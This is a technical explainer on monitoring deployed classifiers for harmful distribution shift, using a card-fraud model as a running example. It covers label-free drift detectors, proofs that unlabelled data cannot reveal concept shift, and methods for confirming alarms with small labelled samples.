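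In the STUDD experiments on 19 data streams, every alarm triggered a request for new labels and a retraining of the model. Of the four label-free detectors, STUDD requested the fewest labels but ranked lowest on average for predictive performance. On a stream of insect measurements with an abrupt change, it did as well as a detector that received every label, with a kappa of 0.79 compared with 0.56 for a model that was never updated. On bicycle rentals, it raised no alarm and kappa stayed at 0.02. A detector that monitored the inputs reached 0.33 on the same stream, though it requested labels for nearly all of it. STUDD triggered no updates on at least six of the 19 streams.

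The method can miss a harmful shift because the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. Teacher and student would both classify the thieves' supermarket payments as safe, so the student would imitate the teacher as well as before.

Disagreement methods also depend on the type of model. Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) tested a version for data streams in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*. They split each batch of new records into two consecutive parts and made two copies of an ensemble of 100 models. They trained one copy on each part with the predicted labels reversed, then compared how much the models within each copy disagreed.

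This worked fairly well for small neural networks but poorly for incremental decision trees, which grow as new records arrive. The table gives results for one artificial stream with five abrupt changes:

| Detector | Average delay, in records | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, neural networks | 490 | 0 |
| Disagreement, decision trees | 2,000 | 18 |
| Comparison of inputs (IBDD) | 64 | 108 |
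| Error rate, with labels (HDDM-W) | 57 | 1 |

Neves and colleagues attribute the failure to how such trees learn. The trees mostly add new branches and rarely revise old ones, so brief training on reversed labels doesn't change their predictions in an informative way. All the streams were artificial, and the finding may not extend to trees trained from scratch. Ginsberg and colleagues report good results for Detectron with boosted decision trees, which are common in fraud detection.

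### When an estimate can clear an alarm

The methods depend on different things staying the same:

| Method | What must hold after the shift | Cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Stated probabilities match observed frequencies | Recalibration on labelled data | Misses confident errors |
| ATC | Confident errors are as common as doubtful correct decisions | One threshold from labelled data | Misses confident errors |
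| Error estimator | False flags are no more common than before | A second model and spare labelled data | Misses errors of a new kind |
| Detectron | Same relation between inputs and labels | New classifiers for every batch | Raises alarms where the model is still right |
| D3M | Same relation, and confidence falls where errors rise | A special last layer and careful tuning | Varies between training runs |
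| STUDD | Imitation gets worse when the teacher does | One extra model | Misses errors that the student copies |

Silence from any of these methods does not make a shift benign. The rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm when harm is nearly certain, so its silence may only mean that there are too few records. To clear a drift alarm, the team has to turn the rule round and require that

upper bound on production error ≤ lower bound on source error + ε

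Suppose the source error lies between 0.11% and 0.13%, and the confidence-based estimate for the new payments lies between 0.12% and 0.14%. The estimate's upper limit of 0.14% is below 0.11% + 0.04% = 0.15%, so the shift is benign if the probabilities are still calibrated.

The fraud team can defend that condition when it knows that only the mix of payments has changed and its labelled data include plenty of the payments that have become more common. Christmas shopping probably meets both requirements. The team can test the estimate on last December's payments, whose labels have arrived, and check it separately for night-time purchases, new shops and large amounts. The condition is hard to defend for the supplier's new codes, because the model had never received them before and the team has no labelled payments with which to check the model's confidence on them.

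Clearing an alarm with an error estimator requires a different assumption than raising one. Because the estimator can miss high errors, the team has to assume that unflagged high errors are no more common than before. In the earlier example, the estimator missed high errors in 3.5% of source records. If it still flags 8% of records, then under this assumption at most 8 + 3.5 = 11.5% have a high error, compared with 10% before. The team can therefore clear the alarm only if the tolerance is at least 1.5 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error.

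Low disagreement is in principle a better reason to clear an alarm than high disagreement is to confirm one. If a serious attempt to find a contradicting model fails, the old data leave little doubt about the new cases, provided that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. But the attempt may also fail because the model used is rigid and learns too slowly to disagree. The team can check for this by running the method on a past shift that was found to be harmful once labels arrived. If the method finds no extra disagreement there either, low disagreement is not a reason to clear the current alarm.

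## What no check without labels can establish

Collecting more unlabelled payments cannot remove the need for the assumptions behind these estimates, because exactly the same payments and scores can occur whether the model performs well or badly.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose the fraud model holds 200 of 100,000 payments and lets 60 frauds through. Its inputs are identical in worlds A and B, but 90% of the held payments are fraudulent in A and only 40% in B. In B, honest customers now make most of the purchases that thieves used to make, at the same shops and hours and for the same amounts.

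| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Held payments that are fraudulent | 180 | 80 |
| Held payments that are legitimate | 20 | 120 |
| Frauds let through | 60 | 60 |
| Error rate | 0.08% | 0.18% |

With the earlier error rate of 0.12% and tolerance of 0.04 percentage points, the shift is benign in world A and harmful in world B, but no label-free check can tell the two apart:

1. A label-free check computes its result from the new inputs, the deployed model, the old labelled data and sometimes random numbers, for example to shuffle records.
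2. The deployed model is a fixed rule, so identical payments get identical scores and the same confidence.
3. The old labelled data are the same in both worlds. A second model trained on them and on the new inputs is therefore the same too, and it disagrees with the deployed model about the same payments.
4. The random numbers have the same distribution in both worlds.
5. The result of the check therefore has the same distribution in both worlds. If the check raises an alarm 5% of the time in world A, it does so 5% of the time in world B.

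Estimates are no more reliable than alarms. On a normal day 70% of held payments are fraudulent, so an estimate based on the model's old calibration would be 70% in both worlds. That is 20 percentage points too low in A and 30 too high in B. The true values are 50 points apart, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 25 points in one of the worlds.

The company wrongly blocks 20 customers in world A and 120 in world B, and some of them will complain. Complaints carry information about the labels, so a check that counts them is not label-free, and the proof does not cover it.

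### An upper limit on detection

Real inputs seldom stay exactly the same, so it helps to know how much a small change in them could reveal. Let P₀ be the distribution of the whole unlabelled sample when the model is healthy, P₁ its distribution when the model is harmed, and δ the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. A check raises an alarm for some set A of possible samples. Since A is itself an event,

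P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ δ

and therefore

detection probability ≤ false-alarm probability + δ

If the check uses random numbers, the inequality holds for each possible draw of them and so also on average.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves an equivalent bound for models that rank stocks. Balanced accuracy can be at most ½(1 + δ), where balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the fraction of healthy periods without an alarm. The bound also covers monitors that add up evidence over many days, provided that δ compares the whole sequences of inputs. If those sequences have the same distribution, waiting longer does not improve balanced accuracy.

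The distance is measured over the whole sample, so it can be large even when the distribution of single payments barely changes. If payments are independent and the distance for one payment is d, the distance for n payments is at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. With d = 0.0001 and 1,000 payments, this bound is 0.095, so a check with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change at most 14.5% of the time. With 100,000 payments, the bound is almost 1 and no longer meaningfully limits the detection rate. A large company may therefore be able to detect a concept shift that changes the input distribution only slightly, but no sample is large enough to detect one that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

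A lack of alarms therefore does not show that a model still performs well. When a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, δ is zero and the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1. A team that put the chance of such a shift at 10% before looking at its monitors should still put it at 10% after a month without alarms.

An alarm also cannot establish, without labels, whether the model is making more mistakes. The payments that produced the PSI of 0.233 could have arrived with the model making no more mistakes than before, or with twice as many. The distribution of payments is the same in both cases, so the alarm is equally likely in both, even if the distance between this week's payments and the reference window is close to 1. A team may know from experience that large shifts tend to be harmful, but it can learn that only from earlier shifts whose labels have arrived.

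### When accuracy can be worked out

Garg and colleagues consider the best case, in which a team has perfect knowledge of the old inputs and labels and of the distribution of the new inputs. They prove that the team can determine the accuracy of every possible classifier on the new data if and only if this knowledge is consistent with just one P(Y|X) for that data.

If only one P(Y|X) is possible, the team can calculate how often a classifier is wrong on each kind of input and average over the new inputs to get its error rate. But if two versions remain possible, the team cannot determine the accuracy of a classifier that labels payments "legitimate" wherever version 1 has the higher probability of fraud and "fraud" wherever version 2 does. For example, if some payments have a 30% probability of fraud under version 1 and 20% under version 2, the label "legitimate" is wrong 30% of the time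 under version 1 and 20% under version 2. This classifier is more likely to be wrong under version 1 on every input where the versions differ, so its accuracy depends on which version is true, and the team cannot tell that from the data.

The proof uses a specially constructed classifier. For a particular model the differences may cancel, for example if fraud moves from one group of payments to another and the model lets both groups through. But worlds A and B show that an ordinary fraud model can also be affected. Garg and colleagues add that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible predictor. A team that could work out any classifier's accuracy without labels could compare all classifiers and keep the best one.

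It follows that no single method works for every type of shift. Take 1,000 old payments from a risky category, 100 of them fraudulent. The model held 70 of the frauds and 90 of the legitimate payments. It now holds 220 of 1,000 new payments, and for simplicity its decision is the only thing the team can observe:

| | Old payments | New, if covariate shift | New, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
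| Payments held | 160 | 220 | 220 |
| Frauds in total | 100 | 124 | 200 |
| Share of held payments that are fraudulent | 44% | 44% | 64% |
| Frauds let through | 30 | 28 | 60 |
| Errors in total | 120 | 152 | 140 |

Under covariate shift, more payments are held, but each held payment is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Under label shift, fraud has doubled. The unlabelled data are the same in both columns, so a method that uses only those data gives the same answer for both and cannot be right about both.

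Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. Their claim that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier is not quite true, because their derivation contains a sign error. The two error rates are equal if both classes are equally common at first and the classifier's cut-off lies halfway between the curves. The conclusion still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

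### Assumptions that make up for missing labels

The obvious reply is that a team often knows something about the shift. If it knows that the shift is purely a covariate shift, it can reweight its old labelled records to match the new mix:

new error = average over old records of [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] · (1 if the model was wrong, otherwise 0)

In the earlier example where daytime payments rose from 60% to 80% of traffic, each old daytime error would count 1.33 times and each old night-time error 0.5 times. The formula requires that every kind of new input also appeared in the old data, so it cannot handle the supplier's new codes, for which p_old(x) is zero.

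For pure label shift, Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced black-box shift estimation in 2018. It uses only the model's decisions and its old error rates. If q is the unknown new share of fraud, then

share held = (share of frauds held) · q + (share of legitimate payments held) · (1 − q)

With the figures from the table, 0.22 = 0.70q + 0.10(1 − q), so q is 0.20. Fraud has risen from 10% to 20% of payments, so each old fraud therefore counts twice and each old legitimate payment counts 0.89 times. The 30 missed frauds become 60 and the 90 wrongly held payments become 80, for the total of 140 errors in the last column. With more than two classes, the method solves one such equation for each class. The model need not be accurate or calibrated, but it must hold frauds and legitimate payments at different rates, or the equation has no unique solution.

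Black-box shift estimation gives badly wrong estimates if the shift is of another type. On a normal day, the fraud model holds 70% of frauds and 0.06% of legitimate payments. In the earlier hot sale, it held 400 of 110,000 payments because many legitimate purchases looked suspicious. The method would estimate about 477 frauds when there were still only 200, and an error rate of 0.19% when the true rate was 0.29%.

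Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the new inputs must be a blend of the old fraudulent and the old legitimate ones. If the team sorts its scores into ten bins and no single value of q reproduces all ten, the label-shift assumption is false. A good fit does not confirm the assumption, however. In the bell-curve example, the new inputs are exactly such a blend but are equally compatible with covariate shift. As long as the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones, unlabelled data cannot refute covariate shift, because they contain no information about whether P(Y|X) has changed.

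### Which changes a detector can find

The survey by Hinder and colleagues describes the same limit in terms of time. The inputs drift if and only if they are statistically dependent on the time of observation. A detector can test this for any stream using only the records and their timestamps. A change in P(Y|X) means the label depends on time even among records with the same inputs, and testing for that requires labels.

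The survey also calls a method "surely drift detecting" if, given enough records, it gives the right answer with any desired probability for every stream. Even a method that met this very demanding standard would not help the fraud team in world B. Without labels, it could only test whether the inputs had drifted. If their distribution was unchanged, it would correctly report no drift while the model's error rate rose by half.

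Labels do not remove every difficulty. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) show that no detector using labels works for all streams, whereas such a detector does exist in the unlabelled case. This result concerns detecting any change in P(Y|X), which is harder than measuring whether one model now makes more mistakes. They also reject the common assumption that a model's error rises and falls with concept drift. In the earlier example of two effects that cancel, the relation between X and Y changes but the average error does not.

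### Demonstrations from 2026

Several studies from 2026 changed the labels in a dataset but not the inputs. A label-free monitor must give exactly the same readings after such a change, so the experimental design guarantees that the monitor will miss it. These experiments illustrate the theorem rather than test it, but they do show how much damage can go unnoticed.

Solozobov divided 590,540 online payments into six 30-day windows, trained a simple fraud model on the first, and then used three monitors to track the model's scores, its confidence and 52 inputs. In one scenario, Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until only 0.2% of payments in the last window counted as fraud, compared with 3.4% originally. The monitors detected this in none of the five later windows. They detected a change in all five when Solozobov added noise to three inputs, with or without altered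 labels.

The table shows the last window. F1 combines the share of frauds the model catches with the share of its fraud verdicts that are correct, and the health score summarises the monitors' readings, with higher values meaning better health:

| Change made | F1, from labels | Health score, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.294 |
| Noise in the inputs | 0.123 | 0.105 |
| Noise in the inputs and altered labels | 0.041 | 0.159 |
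| Altered labels only | 0.008 | 0.294 |

Noise alone did the least damage but gave the worst health score. The combined change was much more harmful but got a better score because its noise was somewhat weaker. In the first noisy window, the monitors reported a change although F1 was practically the same with noise (0.179) as without it (0.178). A 100% detection rate for input shifts is therefore no evidence that the monitors can detect harm. F1 fell after relabelling partly because fraud became rarer, which lowers F1 even for a model that ranks payments equally well.

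In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) repeated the exercise with 1.37 million consumer loans from 2008 to 2018. Flipping between 3% and 25% of the labels changed none of the readings in any of the ten later years. Solozobov fairly calls this a structural verification, since it confirms that no labels had leaked into the monitoring software. The results on the unaltered loan data are more informative, because all four monitors were in alarm every year from 2012 on. A harmful change in 2015 therefore could not have set off a new alarm, even if it had shifted the inputs.

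In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulator from a survey on mental health in the technology industry. Their classifier predicts whether a person has sought treatment, and relies heavily on whether the person's condition interferes with work. In 20 steps, they halved the strength of the link between interference and treatment. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. In the simulator, seeking treatment does not affect any of the inputs, so weakening the link could not change the inputs' distribution.

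However, the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among the 22 inputs still crossed its threshold at 14 of the 21 stages, including the one before any weakening. The researchers attribute these alerts to sampling noise, since the test covers many inputs and each stage has only 500 records. The simulator may also have contributed, because its ages differed slightly from those in the reference data at every stage, with p-values never above 0.23. The alerts would have been just as likely without the change, so an operator who acted on them would have been right about the model only by luck. The theorem allows for such alerts and predicts only that they become no more frequent when the model gets worse.

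Sanderink tested a monitor that averages an error estimator's predictions. On sets of 10,000 small photographs with blur, noise and similar defects added, the average separated conditions that harmed the classifier from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the average stayed the same, so the AUROC was again necessarily 0.500.

In Sanderink's stock-market data, nobody held the inputs fixed, so the setup did not determine the result. The model ranks up to 100 US shares by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. Over 1,865 days, the average predicted error had an AUROC of only 0.55 for identifying days on which the ranking failed, and a version of ATC had 0.47. These results are consistent with a concept shift that the inputs do not reveal, but they are weak evidence for one, because a measure based on past returns, which does use outcomes, scored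 only 0.51 on the same task. Those days may be hard to predict by any method. In the last 84 days, when the inputs had shifted as well, the average predicted error reached an AUROC of 0.75.

### Whether concept shift usually shows in the inputs

The theorem's worst case may be rare, because thieves who find a new method usually buy different things at different times, which changes P(X) along with P(Y|X). Some methods rely on this connection. Solozobov describes one by Sethi and Kantardzic that tracks concept shift indirectly, by counting the records close to a classifier's decision boundary. Solozobov also rates disagreement between models as moderately sensitive to concept shift. Both signals depend only on the inputs, unless one of the models has learned from recent labels. Without such labels, they can respond to a concept shift only if it also changes the distribution of inputs, so an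 adversary can evade them by keeping that distribution the same.

How often concept shift occurs in practice is not well known. In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues built a testbed called WhyShift from five collections of tabular data, and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common type of shift. This counts against assuming pure covariate shift by default. But most of their comparisons are between places, such as two US states, so they are weaker evidence of how often P(Y|X) changes over time within one company. They also do not show how often P(Y|X) changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, since two states differ in both.

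The benchmark by Lukats and colleagues (2024) covers more than 2,700 experimental configurations. According to Solozobov, no detector did best on all types of drift, and fully unsupervised detectors could not detect a change in P(Y|X) unless the inputs shifted too. These results don't show how common such changes are.

Sanderink classifies 23 of the 39 occasions on which the stock ranking began to fail, or 59%, as concept shift only. This means that in the 20 trading days before the failure, a combined measure of drift was not above its average. About half of all randomly chosen periods would probably meet that condition, so 59% is hardly more than chance would produce. Sanderink acknowledges that the classification is partly circular, because it relies on the same drift measure whose weakness it is meant to demonstrate.

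The loan data fit the defender's argument better. Between 2009 and 2017 the default rate rose from 13% to 27%, and in each of those years the inputs differed strongly from those of 2008. But the study does not separate the effect of different borrowers from the effect of a changed relation between inputs and defaults.

How reassuring it is to see no alarm depends on how often harmful shifts leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose harmful shifts occur in 100 of 1,000 weeks, and 40 of them leave the inputs unchanged. A check detects 80% of the other 60 and also raises an alarm in 5% of the remaining 940 weeks. It raises no alarm in 905 weeks, of which 50 are harmful: 12 with shifts it could have detected and 38 with shifts it could not. The probability of harm in a week without an alarm is therefore 5.5%, compared with 10% across all weeks. A check that detected all 60 would lower it only to 4.3%.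 If just five of the 100 harmful shifts left the inputs unchanged, a check that detected the other 95 would lower it to about 0.6%. A team needs labels from past shifts to find out which case is closer to its own.

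## Confirming an alarm with a few labels

The fraud team needs some labelled payments to tell whether the model has got worse. Labelling every payment would cost too much, so teams usually wait for a label-free signal to raise an alarm and then label a small sample. Investigators can get these labels without waiting four months for chargebacks by phoning some cardholders and asking whether they made a payment.

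Take the 1,000 weeks from the last example, of which 100 were harmful. The label-free check raised an alarm in 95 weeks, and 50 of those were harmful. Suppose a team buys 150 labels after each alarm, and this sample confirms 80% of harmful shifts and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. If the sample's errors are independent of the alarm's, the results are:

| Labels bought | Total labels | Harmful weeks found | False confirmations |
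|---|---|---|---|
| After each alarm | 14,250 | 40 | 2 |
| Every week | 150,000 | 80 | 45 |

Waiting for an alarm before labeling uses one tenth as many labels and avoids nearly all the false confirmations, but it finds only half as many harmful weeks.

### How many labels it takes

The figure of 150 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose a model used to be right on 95% of records, and the team wants to know whether its accuracy has dropped to 90%. The team labels n randomly chosen records and counts the model's mistakes. With error rates p₀ = 0.05 before and p₁ = 0.10 after,

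n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 149

The cut-off must be 1.645 standard deviations above the old error rate to keep false confirmations at 5%, and 0.842 standard deviations below the new one to detect 80% of real falls in accuracy. The formula gives the sample size at which these two distances add up to the gap of five percentage points between the error rates.

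The cut-off must be a whole number of mistakes, so the actual rates differ a little from the targets. With 150 labels, a cut-off of 13 mistakes gives 3.9% false confirmations and 75% detection, while a cut-off of 12 gives 7.4% and 83%. A team that needs to meet both targets needs about 170 labels and a cut-off of 14.

Confirming a smaller drop takes far more labels, about 820 for a drop from 95% to 93%. The calculation treats the old accuracy as known. If the team has to estimate it from a sample of the same size as the new one, confirming a drop from 95% to 90% takes about 340 labels in each sample.

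An alarm is hardest to confirm when errors are rare. The fraud model's error rate is 0.12%, and the team tolerates a rise to 0.16%. Confirming a rise of that size takes about 51,000 randomly chosen labels. Even a doubling to 0.24% takes about 6,700, which is more cardholders than the team could phone.

### Choosing which records to label

The team can do much better if it knows which payments to check. On a normal day, 70% of the payments that the model holds are fraudulent. In world B of the last section, honest customers had begun making many of those purchases, and only 40% of held payments were fraudulent. The team could phone the cardholders behind 20 randomly chosen held payments and confirm a problem if at least 10 were legitimate. This check would wrongly confirm a problem on 4.8% of normal days and detect world B 87% of the time. It would not reveal whether the model had begun to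 let more fraud through.

To estimate the overall error rate, the team can label doubtful payments more often than others and then correct for having done so. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 100,000 payments have scores near the cut-off, and these contain 80 of the 120 errors. The team labels 500 of them and 500 of the other 99,000. It finds about 40 errors, so the raw error rate in the sample is 4%. Weighting each group by its share of all payments brings the estimate back to the true figure:

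1% · (80 / 1,000) + 99% · (40 / 99,000) = 0.12%

The gain is modest here. The estimate is about as precise as one from 1,500 random labels, because 40 errors are among the payments that look safe. Each label in that group represents 198 payments, so finding one error there adds 198 errors to the estimate.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine two ways of choosing which records to label. They divide the records into groups, for instance by customer age, and give each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, they draw records with a probability that depends on the model's score, usually favouring records whose scores suggest an uncertain prediction. They then weight each labelled mistake by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimate is right on average even if the scores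 are poorly calibrated, as long as every record the model might have got wrong has some chance of selection.

On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. Most gains were smaller. With 500 labels on credit-default data, the method was 1.4 times as efficient as random sampling. On a breast-cancer dataset, choosing by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made the method 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of digits, the groups made the estimate less efficient. A team can test the method on old labelled data before relying on it.

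### Two early designs

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, built a detector called MD3 that requests labels only after an alarm. It watches the margin density, which is the share of records close to the model's decision boundary, where the model is least sure. MD3 works as follows:

1. Estimate the normal margin density and accuracy from labelled training data, together with how much each varies between parts of those data.
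2. Update the margin density after every new record, giving recent records more weight.
3. Raise an alarm if it moves more than two standard deviations from normal in either direction.
4. Request labels for the next batch of records, typically 500 or 2,500.
5. If accuracy on the batch is more than two standard deviations below normal, confirm the alarm and retrain the model on the batch. Otherwise, count the alarm as false.

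MD3 therefore applies the performance standard: an alarm is false if the labels show no significant fall in accuracy. Sethi and Kantardzic tested it on four security datasets, with these results for the version based on a linear classifier:

| Dataset | Accuracy without updates | Accuracy with MD3 | Accuracy with every label | Labels MD3 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 18.9% |
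| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 12.6% |
| Phishing | 86.9% | 91.7% | 92.9% | 5.3% |
| Network intrusion | 79.6% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 7.9% |

MD3 raised six alarms, two of them false, while a detector that compared the inputs raised twelve, seven of them false. One of MD3's false alarms, on the spam data, came with a small drop in accuracy that was below the limit, so a team with a stricter limit might have counted the alarm as true.

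The method fails when a change happens far from the decision boundary. In one artificial example, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points while the margin density moved by at most five. A comparison of the inputs showed a large change. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic shifts rare, but a fraud model can also fail on a smaller scale away from its boundary. The supermarket payments that thieves began to exploit had very low scores, so they would not have changed the margin density.

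Yu and colleagues published two versions of Request-and-Reverify a year after MD3. One tracks how unsure the model is about its decisions. After an alarm, it requests labels for the same number of records from before and after the suspected change, trains a new classifier on each set, and tests each classifier on the other set. It confirms the alarm if either classifier's error is unusual compared with the errors obtained when the records are randomly shuffled between the two sets. This version also discards alarms when the labels show no loss of accuracy, but it measures the new classifiers' accuracy, not the deployed model's.

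The other version raises an alarm when a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds a shift in any feature. It then uses labels to test whether the joint distribution of any feature and the label has changed. That distribution also changes in a pure covariate shift, so this version can confirm an alarm even when the model is as accurate as before, which makes it a poor test of harm. It also requested labels for more than 96% of the records in two of the eight artificial streams.

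The version based on uncertainty did better. On three real datasets, it requested labels for 14% to 31% of the records, and every drift it confirmed was real. It found all the drifts in two of the datasets but only 14% of those in the third, which recorded people's typing. On an artificial stream in which the relation between inputs and labels changed but the inputs did not, neither version raised an alarm, so neither requested any labels. Three detectors that received every label found these changes easily.

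### Buying labels when there is no alarm

A team can catch such silent failures by also labelling some data in weeks without an alarm. *MLDemon* (2021) combines unlabelled data with a small number of expert labels to keep a running estimate of the model's current performance, and determines when more labels are worth their cost.

In the example of 1,000 weeks, 905 weeks passed without an alarm, and 50 of those were harmful. Labelling 150 records in every fifth week without an alarm would take about 27,000 more labels. This would find eight of the 50 if each harmful shift lasted only a week, but it would find most shifts if they lasted for months, because several checks would fall within each one. Regular samples are therefore most useful for catching lasting changes, such as a new fraud method that keeps working until somebody notices. They also give the team a recent measure of normal accuracy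 to compare with the sample it takes after an alarm.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A second model can make a small set of labels go further by guessing the labels of the remaining records. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, call these guesses synthetic labels. They are substitute labels, and some of them will be wrong. The method uses the true labels to measure and remove the resulting bias:

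estimated error = η · S_U + (T_L − η · S_L)

S_U is the deployed model's error on the unlabelled records, measured against the substitutes. T_L and S_L are its errors on the labelled records, measured against the true labels and the substitutes respectively. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the substitutes.

Suppose the team has 1,500 unlabelled and 100 labelled records, and η is 1. The deployed model disagrees with the substitutes on 8% of the unlabelled records and 7% of the labelled ones. According to the true labels, the model was wrong on 10% of the labelled records. The substitutes understated the error on those records by three percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 8% + 3% = 11%.

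Bad substitute labels make this estimate noisier but do not bias it. If the substitutes were coin tosses, the model would disagree with about half of them in both groups of records, and the two disagreement rates would cancel on average. With a true error rate of 10%, the estimate's standard deviation would be 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for the 100 true labels alone. If the substitutes also gave an error rate of 10% and mostly marked the same records as mistakes as the true labels do, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would fall to about 2 points.

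The best weight depends on how closely the two kinds of error agree:

η = Cov(true error, substitute error) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(substitute error)]

where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled records. For the good substitutes, η is 0.75, and the estimate is as precise as one from 250 true labels. For the coin tosses, η is zero and the method ignores them. In practice, the system estimates η from earlier steps. If it used the current labels, it might pick the weight that happened to suit them, and the estimate would no longer be right on average.

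Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule instead of error rates measured from true labels alone. The estimate at each step is unbiased however poor the substitutes are, so the rule's anytime-valid bounds still hold and still limit false alarms. Poor substitutes can only delay a true alarm. The method needs at least one true label in each step, and the labelled records must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. If a team labels only suspicious payments, it violates the second condition and the limit on false alarms is no longer guaranteed.

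In the experiments, each step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled records. The image test added more and more noise to small photographs, and a larger network supplied the substitutes. The language-model test monitored a small model that answered questions, which became harder from step 200 on. The table shows approximate steps:

| | Images | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 600 | 280 |
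| Alarm with true and substitute labels | 760 | 500 |
| Alarm with true labels only | 800 | 530 |
| Alarm without labels | none | not reported |

Substitutes shortened the delay by a fifth in the image test and by about an eighth in the other. These reductions are useful but modest, and both tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A team that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer with either method.

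Better substitutes led to earlier alarms. In the language-model test, the alarm came at step 509 on average with substitutes from the weakest of five models and at step 450 with those from the strongest, GPT-4.1. With the weight η fixed at 1, the weakest model's substitutes led to an alarm at step 528, almost the same step as with true labels alone. In a further test with inaccurate substitutes, the adaptive weight did about as well as true labels alone, while the fixed weight could do worse.

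When labels are missing at some steps, Zhang and colleagues use a label-free lower bound for those steps. The bound requires an assumption about how often a proxy for the error gives false signals, similar to the assumption behind the error estimators described earlier. The combined method still detected harm sooner than using true labels alone, but its guarantee now depends on the proxy.

### Language models as judges

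Many companies use a language model to judge another model's answers. Its verdicts are only a substitute for ground truth, because the judge can be wrong, and it may be wrong about the same questions as the model it judges. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the software library glide, simulates a customer-service assistant that sometimes invents facts. Each week a language model judges 100 conversations, and people review 20 of them.

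The company allows invented facts in at most 30% of conversations, and the true rate is 28%. The simulated judge's verdicts give a rate of about 38%, ten percentage points too high, so a company that relied on them alone would think the assistant was over the limit from the start. The 20 human reviews correct this bias.

Running a fresh test every week can raise false alarms even when each test uses human reviews to correct the judge. On a simulated stream with no change, weekly intervals corrected this way raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the anytime-valid monitor raised none.

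In a second simulation, the true rate began to climb after week 15 and eventually reached 63%. The weekly tests raised their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed. The monitor raised no alarm until week 38, when the weekly rate was about 55%. Much of this delay arose because the monitor averages over all weeks since launch, and that average did not pass 30% until about week 25.

### Separating input change from concept shift

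A fall in accuracy does not reveal whether the inputs or their relation to the labels changed. Oda separates the two with a pair of classifiers that try to tell old records from new ones. One sees only the inputs, and the other sees the inputs and the labels. If Z marks the window a record came from, then

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

where I measures how much the quantities after the semicolon reveal about Z. The last term is what the labels add once the inputs are known. It is zero if P(Y|X) has not changed, however far the inputs have moved. In world B, the classifier that sees only inputs would find nothing, while the one that also sees labels could recognise the new payments.

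The monitor reports a concept shift if the last term is large enough, and an input change if only the other term is. When the windows' inputs barely overlap, it reports that the windows cannot be compared, because they have too few similar records to compare labels. In 40 runs on artificial streams, it raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified every type correctly. With so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%.

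The distinction affects whether retraining is worthwhile. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. After one of the concept shifts, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. A change in P(Y|X) can leave a model's error the same, so a team still has to measure accuracy before calling the shift harmful.

Oda also delayed the labels, which postponed the detection of concept shift by exactly the same amount:

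| Label delay, in records | Concept shift detected after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 records |
| 1,000 | 2,300 records |
| 2,000 | 3,300 records |

Detection of input change was unaffected because it uses no labels. A payment company that relies on chargebacks would therefore learn of an input change at once but might wait months to learn of a concept shift. Phoning cardholders shortens that wait, but this monitor needs labels for whole windows of records, not just a few dozen.

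### How labels can mislead

The calculations above assume that the labelled records are a random sample and that the labels are correct. MD3 labels the next batch of records after an alarm, and these may all come from one night or one concert sale. Labels for such similar payments give less information than labels for independent ones. Drawing the sample at random from the whole target window avoids this. A randomly drawn sample can still become biased if cardholders who lost money are more likely to answer the phone, because the completed cases will then contain too high a share of fraud.

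The model's decision sometimes determines whether an outcome can be observed. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay but never learns whether rejected ones would have. Likewise, a payment that the fraud model holds cannot lead to a chargeback. The model lets 60 frauds through in both world A and world B, so the company receives the same chargebacks in both. But the error rate is 0.08% in A and 0.18% in B, and the difference comes entirely from the held payments. The team therefore has to investigate some held payments directly. A lender can get the missing labels by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and accepting some losses.

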